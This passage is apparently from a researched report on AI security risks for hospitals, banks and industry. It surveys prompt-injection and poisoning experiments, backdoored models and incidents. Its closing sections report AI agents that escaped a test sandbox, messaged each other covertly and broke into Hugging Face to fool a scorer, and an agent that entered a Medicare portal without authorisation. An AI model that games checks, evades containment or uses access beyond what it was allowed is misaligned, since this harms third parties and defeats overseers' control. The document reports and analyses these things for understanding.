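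Comparisons within the second competition are more useful. Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. More capable models were slightly more robust on average, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. A hospital therefore can't assume that the model that answers medical questions best will also be the hardest to attack. Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more to robustness than a model's general ability.

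Some attacks also transferred from one model to others. The 44 attacks in the benchmark that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template needed only small changes to succeed in 21 scenarios and against nine models, and all the attacks built on it came from a single competitor. This is a worry for critical applications because a bank and its backup supplier may use different models and still be vulnerable to the same attack.

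The organisers have repeated the competition several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a round in the last quarter of 2025 and five more in 2026, up to August. Developers now use some of the attacks from these rounds to test new models.

### What developers report about their own models

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes one test that OpenAI ran itself and one that it ran with Gray Swan.

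In OpenAI's own test, an automated attacker called GPT-Red hid instructions in material that the model would read. The attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.21% of the time against Astra, about an eighteenth as often. In Gray Swan's outside test, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, or to about a third. The two tests count different things, so the size of the improvement would differ somewhat anyway. But OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, and a model should do best against the kind of attacker it was trained against, so I would give Gray Swan's test more weight.

 

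Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July figures for Claude Opus 5, which also come from a Gray Swan test. The success rate of prompt injection attacks fell from 0.5% with Opus 4.8 to 0.2% with Opus 5 for a single attempt, and from 5.5% to 2.0% for 15 attempts. The best model from another developer, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% for 15 attempts.

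Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable because OpenAI and Anthropic used different sets of attacks. OpenAI's set had 1,810, while TechFeed reports 1,130 for Anthropic's. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both comparisons, and its rate was about a third higher in OpenAI's (27.0%) than in Anthropic's (20.0%). Astra's rate is more than four times Opus 5's, so Opus 5 is probably still the more robust of the two, though these figures don't show by how much.

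Even the ranking of models can change with the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's results, two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), did slightly better than Sol (3.77%). But in the Gray Swan results that Schneier on Security quotes, Sol was the most robust of the GPT-5.6 versions.

Safeguards in the product around the model also affect how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and that Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. Web browsing was much more vulnerable without safeguards. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, the result behind The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.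 This is a strong result, but even if the scenarios had been a random sample of browsing tasks, it would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of tasks (at 95% confidence). The scenarios weren't a random sample, and attackers look for tasks that testers left out.

Google has published less. VentureBeat found that the company claimed Gemini 3 was more resistant to prompt injection but gave no absolute rates. The best available comparison comes from Dziemian and colleagues, who reran the successful attacks from their competition. These worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the difference arises because competitors had written some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

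The same problem affects the Gray Swan scores for Opus 5 and Astra. The 15 attempts come from a collection of attacks that people had written earlier, mostly against other models. After the competition in late 2025, Gray Swan also gave developers the attacks on their own models so that they could improve those models. If it did so after later rounds, some of the progress may be against familiar attacks. Much of the improvement across generations is probably real because it is so large, but 2.0% is not the success rate to expect from a patient attacker who studied Opus 5.

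### Poisoned data, leaks, tampered parts and unsafe code

Prompt injection is the most tested attack, but attackers can also tamper with a model's training data. Developers collect much of this data from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They were trying to create a backdoor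 that would make a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared but behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. An attacker who can publish 250 web pages therefore doesn't need more to attack a larger model.

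This falls short of a practical attack on a hospital. Gibberish is easy to notice, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. More harmful behaviour, such as misdirecting an agent's payments when a certain name appears, might also require more poisoned documents.

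A tampered model file avoids some of these obstacles, because the attacker alters a finished model and then offers it for download. Souly and colleagues showed what such a model could be like, though they did not study distribution. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely available model, on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The tampered model still refused harmful requests unless they included the trigger. It also did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned model, so someone who ran only those tests would find nothing wrong.

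Tool connectors, the software that links a model to services such as email or a database, create a similar problem. The model reads a description of each tool to decide when to use it, and the connector's supplier writes that description. In *MCPTox*, Wang and colleagues (2025) put hostile instructions into such descriptions, using 353 tools from 45 real servers. The most vulnerable of the 20 models they tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, followed the instructions in 72.8% of cases. The supplier of one tool could therefore influence what an agent does with its other tools.

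Models can also leak their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found an unusual request that made ChatGPT abandon its normal style and repeat training text. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some with people's contact details, and confirmed them by matching the output against a large collection of web text. Although the attack was on a 2023 model, it still matters for a hospital that wants to train a model on patient records, because ChatGPT's behaviour in everyday use had given no sign of how much it had memorised.

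Finally, a model can write insecure code without anyone attacking it. Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, had GitHub's Copilot complete 89 programming tasks, chosen because mistakes in them often cause security problems. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The rate for ordinary programming would probably be lower, and current models are far better at programming.

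Attackers can exploit this kind of error when a model invents the name of a package, a piece of ready-made code that programmers download by name. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and checked whether the recommended packages existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models did not exist. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions. An attacker can find such a name, publish harmful code under it and wait for someone to follow the model's advice. The study did not measure how often this happens.

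### From success rates to real risk

These experiments show that the flaws exist, that they affect models from every major developer included in the competitions, and that people without special access can exploit them under test conditions. This establishes part of the first step in the claim about trust. Whether the flaws matter in a particular use depends on factors that the experiments held fixed or left out.

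The number of successful attacks on a system is roughly the number of hostile texts it reads multiplied by the rate at which they succeed. Laboratory tests estimate the success rate, but even an improved test would not show how common hostile texts are in actual use. The study of real résumés counted them. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 outside documents a month and follows 0.2% of hostile instructions. It will suffer a successful attack about every five months on average if one document in a hundred is hostile, but only about every 4,000 years if one in a million is.

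The success rate may also be too high or too low for the system in question. Competitors in the arena that Dziemian and colleagues describe could see the conversation before they wrote their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A criminal who emails a hospital usually has neither advantage. But competitors had only one turn to mislead the agent and were competing for a share of $40,000, while a real attacker may have months and a much larger reward.

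These problems affect comparisons between models less than they affect the absolute figures. If one model falls to far fewer attacks than another under the same conditions, a buyer has a reason to prefer it, though the reversal among the GPT-5.6 versions is a reason not to rely on small gaps. Tests on finished products would also help. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public contest in which people attack agent software that is already in commercial use. Such a contest removes some of the artificial conditions, but its participants attack to win a prize, so it can't measure how often other people would try.

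## Attack experiments in medicine, finance and industrial control

A programmer can usually restore the earlier version of a file after an attacker misleads a coding agent, but nobody can take back a dose that a patient has swallowed. Hospitals and banks also work with material from many outsiders, such as scans that another clinic sends on a disc. The answer an attacker wants may look ordinary. Radiologists see healthy scans every day, so a false report of "no tumour" gives them no particular reason to look again.

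### Medical advice

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and chatbots. The attacker wanted the model to recommend a bad treatment in each of 12 scenarios. These included red ginseng for a patient with blood in the stool, the opioid oxycodone for a tension headache, and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

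Each conversation had six turns. In the third, when the patient asked for treatment, software added hidden text to the patient's message. The text justified the treatment by citing the patient's own circumstances in the milder scenarios and invented guidelines or research reviews in the most dangerous ones. The attack succeeded if the model recommended the treatment in the fourth turn.

The main experiment used three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each went through every scenario three times with the hidden text and three times without it, for a total of 216 conversations. The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 attempts (94.4%), while 4 of the 108 conversations without hidden text produced an unsafe recommendation. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the unsafe recommendation persisted in the sixth turn, after the patient had asked whether it was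 safe.

Five clinicians rated the possible harm. Lee and colleagues report success in 33 of 36 attempts in extremely harmful scenarios and 42 of 45 in highly harmful ones. They seem to have swapped these two results, because they list five extremely harmful scenarios (45 attempts) and four highly harmful ones (36). The swap would matter little, since both rates are above 90%.

In October 2025, the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models, attacking each five times. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug all five times and Claude Sonnet 4.5 four times. None recommended it without the attack. With samples this small, five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55% (at 95% confidence).

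The attacker in this study can change what the patient sends, for example through a malicious browser extension. Marking outside documents as untrusted wouldn't help, because the hidden text is part of the patient's own message. But someone who controls the browser could probably also rewrite the reply on the screen without misleading the model. The experiment is therefore better evidence that fabricated medical research can mislead models than that attackers have a new way to reach patients.

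In the experiments, no clinician checked the model's advice before it reached the patient. In practice, a pregnant woman needs a prescription to get thalidomide but can buy red ginseng without one. The ginseng attacks, which succeeded in all 45 attempts, may therefore be the more realistic danger, even though the clinicians rated them less harmful.

Standard medical benchmarks, which Lee and colleagues didn't run, would not have revealed the problem, because prompt injection leaves the model unchanged and its score on a test of medical knowledge stays the same. A benchmark has to include attacks to measure them. *MPIB* (2026) includes them in 9,697 clinical cases, some with hostile text in the user's message and others with it in documents the model retrieves. It scores clinical harm separately from attack success, since a model can follow an injected instruction without endangering anyone.

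### Hidden text in scans and surgical video

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the attacker alters what the hospital gives the model. The images came from 18 patients with clearly visible, confirmed cancers and included liver scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides. The injected text told the model to describe the organ but say that it looked healthy. This text appeared in the prompt, beside the image, or beside another image that the model received first.

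Clusmann and colleagues made 594 attacks on four models in 2024. Without an attack, the models missed between 17% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 41% (Reka Core) of the cancers. Under attack, they missed between 57% and 92%. The reported attack success rates, which measure only the increase in missed cancers, were 33% for Claude 3 Opus, 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51% for Reka Core and 67% for GPT-4o.

A missed cancer can be fatal, but even without an attack, the models' error rates were too high for unsupervised diagnosis. Clusmann and colleagues ran no standard medical benchmark, but a hospital that tested these models on ordinary scans would have had enough reason to reject them. The attacks matter more for future models that pass such a test.

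Some of the text was tiny or almost the same colour as its background. Clusmann and colleagues describe it as not obvious to human observers, but they didn't test this on anyone. Hiding the text by colour made little difference with GPT-4o and Reka Core. With Claude 3 Opus, the attack mostly failed when the text was hidden this way, and the share of missed cancers fell from 69% to 14%.

They also tried two defences. One reminded the model to follow the highest ethical standards, and the other had a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the first answer. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly. The ethical reminder reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against it from 64.8% to 27.8%.

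Two of the same researchers later took part in a similar study of surgery, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026). The study showed four models 100 short video clips and gave them eight kinds of task, such as detecting bleeding or finding a sponge left in the abdomen. The attacker added a false sentence to the prompt or a false label to the video, for example "No bleeding detected".

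| Model | Accuracy without attack | With a false sentence in the prompt | With a false label throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| o4-mini | 65% | 21% | 24% |

Even a label in a single frame reduced o4-mini's accuracy, to 44% when it was in the first frame and 39% when it was in the last. In a separate test of bleeding detection, Zhang and colleagues disguised the label as a readout from surgical equipment. The share of bleeds that o4-mini detected fell from 80% to 50%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 93%.

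Zhang and colleagues conclude that a surgical team watching the screen is not a sufficient safeguard, but no surgeons took part in the study. A surgeon would presumably notice heavy bleeding even if the label was wrong. A forgotten sponge is easier to overlook, so a false "no sponge detected" could do more harm.

### False facts in training data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who never accesses the hospital's systems. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, and TechSpot reports that they targeted general medicine, neurosurgery and medications.

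Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content increased by 4.8%. The attack needed 2,000 false articles, which cost $5 to generate. The 4.8% is an increase over a model with clean training data, so it isn't comparable with the 94.4% in the study of medical advice. The poisoning has a much smaller effect per answer, but it could reach everyone who uses the model.

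NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, says that the most popular open medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) also reports that benchmark performance was unchanged. This is likely because a broad medical exam contains few questions on any one topic, so a model can be wrong about vaccines and still pass.

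Alber and colleagues had more success checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

The researchers put the false articles into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to publish them, and a developer's filters might remove them. The percentage may also be a poor guide to larger models, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data, at least for a backdoor that made models produce gibberish.

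An attacker who has the model file can plant errors more directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes how changing 1.1% of a model's parameters inserted false medical facts. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 such facts. The model still performed well on other biomedical tasks, so ordinary tests would probably not reveal the change, as with Souly and colleagues' tampered Llama model.

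*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection as "often more pressing than data poisoning" for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. This judgement is not backed by attack counts, but it is plausible. An attacker may wait months to learn whether poisoning training data worked, but can retry an attack that puts malicious instructions in a referral letter the next day.

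### Whether specialists notice

Hospitals often plan to have a doctor check the AI's work. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested whether radiologists could recognise mammograms manipulated to mislead an AI classifier, which labelled images as cancerous or not. The researchers trained image generators to remove signs of cancer from some mammograms and add them to others. Of 363 images that the classifier had judged correctly, it misclassified 251 (69.1%) after they were altered. It misclassified 42 of the 44 images from which signs of cancer had been removed.

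Five breast imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them altered, was real. Afterwards they studied 100 pairs of real and altered images and repeated the test with new images.

| Experience in breast imaging | Altered images recognised, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
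| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Training clearly helped one radiologist. Another caught more altered images but also rejected more real ones, and the least experienced caught fewer.

These radiologists knew they had to judge whether the images were real, which doctors don't normally do. But they lacked the patient's history and earlier scans, which might have exposed a fake. False alarms would also be a problem in a clinic, where altered images are presumably rare. If one mammogram in 1,000 were altered, the radiologist who did best before training would wrongly reject about 84 real images for every altered one she caught.

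A doctor's check works better against some of these attacks than others. The hidden text in the cancer study left the tumour visible, so a radiologist who read the scan herself could still find it. If an attacker removes the tumour from the image, the scan shows healthy tissue to both the radiologist and the AI.

The same problem arises when one model checks another. The supervisor in the cancer study received the same manipulated image as the model it supervised. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) points out that in earlier safety studies of cooperating medical agents, the attacker misled a single agent or interfered with the agents' debate. The remaining agents had an unaltered record to work from and could object. If the false text is in the patient's record, all the agents may read it. A second opinion is therefore most useful when it draws on information the attacker hasn't changed, such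 as an earlier scan or a conversation with the patient.

### Trading agents

*TradeTrap* (2025) described attack research in finance as limited and mostly about standalone models answering questions, which shows little about agents that collect data, keep records of their holdings and place orders. Several papers in 2026 tested such agents.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) compares false information with injected instructions as methods of attack. False information succeeded 62% of the time on average, and injected instructions 14%. False facts were the most effective kind, succeeding 79.1% of the time, while text that claimed the authority to give orders succeeded 22.8% of the time.

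The difference makes sense because a trading agent has a fixed objective. An order to ignore its instructions conflicts with that objective, whereas a false report of a company's losses looks like the information the agent is supposed to act on. The labels in the surgical videos worked the same way, by giving the model a false finding rather than a command. Methods that separate instructions from data can't stop such false information, and a model that does well on an ordinary prompt injection test may still be unsafe as a trader.

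False news also misleads human traders, so a bank would need to know whether an agent does worse than the people it replaces. The agent might also be able to check the news against other evidence, which *AutoRedTrader* (2026) tested in simulated Bitcoin trading. Its attacker rewrote misleading financial text according to how the agent had reacted. The attacks became less effective when the agent also received evidence from past prices.

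*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) covers more of the crimes that concern banks. In its tests of indirect attacks, the user is honest and unaware of the attack, and the attacker can only plant text where the agent will read it. The 13 types of harm include making far more trades than the customer requested and sending scam messages in the firm's name.

Other tests assume conditions that favor the attacker. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examines academic trading systems. One of its scenarios assumes that the software doesn't strictly separate the owner's instructions, users' requests, tool permissions and memory. Another begins with the attacker controlling an agent that other agents trust. Such tests can show how damage might spread, but to estimate its own risk, a bank would need a test with its own trading limits and approval rules switched on. The bank would also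 learn little from tests of trading agents about AI that approves loans or investigates fraud.

### Oversight and newer models

The medical experiments leave out much of what happens between a model's answer and a patient's treatment.

| Experiment | What the attacker must be able to change | Human check in the test | Newest AI tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | The patient's message | None | Leading models from 2025 |
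| Cancer images | The prompt or the images | None | Leading models from 2024 |
| Surgical video | The prompt or the video | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025 |
| Poisoned training data | Text that developers collect for training | None before an answer reached a user | Models trained on the altered data |
| Mammograms | The stored image | Radiologists judged the images, not the AI's answers | A classifier built for the study |

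A doctor's involvement would prevent some of the harm, but it's hard to say how much. Artsi and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 50 physicians had help from a language model. The model alone was 90% accurate, yet the physicians diagnosed no better with it than without it. They evidently didn't copy all its answers, so they might also reject some false ones. But they tended to list a narrower range of possible diagnoses, which raises the worry that they relied on it too much.

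None of the three medical prompt injection experiments included a model released in 2026. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs in February 2026, but on models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models are much harder to attack in general tests, so the medical attacks would probably succeed less often against some current systems. But the improvement may not fully carry over to these attacks, because developers mostly measure whether a model obeys hostile instructions in outside material. In the advice study, the hidden text appeared to come from the patient, and the surgical labels contained no instructions.

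Results from general tests also do not always predict results from medical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant of the four models in the surgical study, but it had the highest attack success rate in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported. A hospital would learn more by testing the model it plans to buy on its intended task.

### Industrial control

These success rates don't carry over to AI connected to an industrial control system, the equipment and software that operate machinery such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. None of the medical or financial experiments involved such a system, and misleading a model has different consequences there. Many plants have separate protective equipment that stops a machine when pressure or temperature passes a limit, regardless of what the control software does, so a successful attack might cause an expensive shutdown rather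 than an explosion. Without such equipment, the same false output could be far more dangerous.

A useful experiment would connect the model to a simulated plant and put false text where an outsider could plausibly place it, such as in a contractor's maintenance report. The researchers would run it with and without an operator who has to approve the model's actions, and with the protective equipment working. They could then measure how often the plant left its safe operating range and how quickly the operator noticed. The share of attacks that misled the model would not be enough, because a plant's owner needs to know how many of them get past the operator and the protective equipment.

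## Reported flaws and breaches in deployed systems

Case reports can add to experiments by showing what has happened to systems outside the laboratory. The record since 2025 includes flaws that researchers demonstrated without any known victim, attacks that harmed someone, and agents that went beyond their authorisation and got into other organisations' computers, although no attacker had told them to.

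These cases probably affect trust in different ways. News of a demonstrated flaw often comes with news of a fix, so a customer may conclude either that the product is weak or that the checks on it work. After a theft, it is harder to believe that the checks work, although customers may blame the thieves. When an agent breaks into a computer by itself, people can blame only its developer and whoever was running it. The victim may never have bought the agent, in which case refusing to adopt it would not have prevented the harm.

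### Flaws with no known victim

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that uses a company's emails, documents and other files to answer employees' questions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot send some of this material out of the company just by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the flaw, which Aim Labs named EchoLeak, put at risk any data in Copilot's context, which is the text the model is given when it answers.

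Microsoft finished a patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that the flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft made the fix on its own side, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said no attacker had reached sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) credits the private disclosure with preventing harm.

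EchoLeak adds to the laboratory evidence because Copilot was a commercial product with its defences switched on. The attack got past its prompt injection filter, much as adaptive attacks beat the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested. Willison (2025) wrote that a dozen other products had already shown the same kind of flaw. He expects it wherever a system combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out, so patching one product doesn't fix the others.

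A hospital whose staff used Copilot that spring had a product vulnerable to EchoLeak for about four months after Microsoft learned of the flaw. Its security officer may have read about the flaw in June, but its board had no patch to approve or loss to explain and may never have heard of it. In that case, the flaw would not have reduced the board's trust in Copilot.

GitHub's connector for agents had a weakness that was harder to repair. Programmers keep code on GitHub in public and private repositories, and the connector lets an agent work in both. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) described how a stranger could post a message in a public repository and get the owner's agent to leak material from private ones. In the demonstration, the agent disclosed the user's salary, a relocation plan and the names of personal projects, according to Securing Intelligence's *Exploiting the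 Model Context Protocol* (2025).

DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant (Beurer-Kellner also worked on the design patterns described earlier) saw the vulnerability as a problem of architecture. The connector's code contained no error for GitHub to correct. Developers could protect themselves by checking each action before the agent took it, but the researchers suspected that many had chosen to "always allow" actions.

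In August, GitHub (2025) announced a check for passwords and access keys in the data that agents send to or from public repositories. This blocks some of the most damaging leaks, but it doesn't cover other private information, such as salaries, so it would probably have let through everything in Invariant's demonstration. A manager who went by severity scores would have worried most about EchoLeak, which Microsoft had already fixed, rather than the GitHub weakness, which still needed attention.

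### Attacks that harmed someone

In September 2025, the publisher of a connector called postmark-mcp used it to steal email. The package let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a service that sends email for other businesses. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package. The publisher released 15 harmless versions on npm, a public library of ready-made code, and then, on 17 September, one that secretly sent him a copy of every email. The copied emails included password reset links, invoices and customer data, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*.

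The number of emails stolen is uncertain. Koi Security, which discovered the theft, wrote of "thousands upon thousands of stolen emails". Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* gives Koi's estimate as 3,000 to 15,000 emails and warns that the true number may be smaller. Koi based the estimate on weekly downloads, which SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* puts at 1,500, but ThaiCERT reports only about 1,643 downloads in total. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the downloads came within about a week. Some people who downloaded the package may also never have used it.

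The assistant sent the emails its owner wanted, and the connector copied them without anyone misleading the model. A package unrelated to AI could leak a company's email in the same way. Koi argues that AI makes the problem worse because an assistant may use such a tool hundreds of times a day with nobody reviewing what it does. This is plausible, but ordinary software also sends email automatically. The theft is therefore stronger evidence of the risk from unvetted packages than of the risk from language models, though customers whose invoices leaked may not care about the difference.

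A similar trick worked on people looking for AI models. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI repository reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending, Delivered Rust Infostealer* (2026) reports that the repository delivered data-stealing software to 244,000 users. If that number comes from downloads, it has the same weakness as Koi's. OpenAI, like Postmark, had no part in the theft committed under its name. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer, a security company, reported it.

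Attackers have reportedly used AI agents in some recent breaches. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an investigation by Spain's data protection agency into a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (Bureau of AI, 2026) reports that David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, said on CNN that AI agents had stolen data from one of his customers and encrypted its entire file system within 14 minutes. He said the company noticed about four and a half hours later. He didn't name the company, and nobody has independently verified his account.

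Cases like these give a bank reason to doubt its defences, so it might buy more AI to improve them. They have little bearing on whether the bank can trust its own AI.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models escaped this environment and broke into Hugging Face.

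According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private files belonging to other security tests. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

The breach followed two months of warning signs:

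| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tried to get around the block on its internet access |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed an agent leaving messages for others and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | A server failed, and OpenAI discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it |
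| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the safeguards in its products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. If so, a hospital that uses a released model has less to fear than the incident suggests. But OpenAI made this claim about its own products after the breach, and the outside investigators didn't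 check it.

Those investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Two were employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

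Early accounts, such as Fortune (2026) in July, reported that the agents were looking for the test answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Many had received tasks that were mistakenly impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. In their recorded reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. They broke into a real company to get around this check, which METR understands OpenAI had never built. This is an extreme example of specification gaming. The explanation also changed within a month, which is a reason for caution about first reports.

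METR's account has its own limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It had about 1,300 long transcripts to examine, so it relied heavily on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". METR also says it considered whether its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

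### The Medicare portal and other breaches

The breach of an Australian health portal did less damage but took longer to become public. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions. When it couldn't get the figures it needed, it found a way into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

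Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed a Services Australia address for tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. News outlets reported it on 24 September, including iTnews in *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*.

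OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he admitted that the company should have told them much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

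OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that agents used an exposed access key to retrieve configuration information and aggregate survey statistics from a health reporting system in Victoria.

The Medicare case may damage trust in OpenAI more than trust in its models' abilities, because the harm was small but the delay was long. Even if integrity is not something a model can have, a hospital that buys an agent also relies on the developer's integrity to report when something has gone wrong.

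OpenAI's handling of another incident raised the same concern. In September, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts that AI agents had written on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged not disclosing the episode publicly. The company discussed it publicly only after a Reuters story, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), which also reports a new internal process for raising safety problems.

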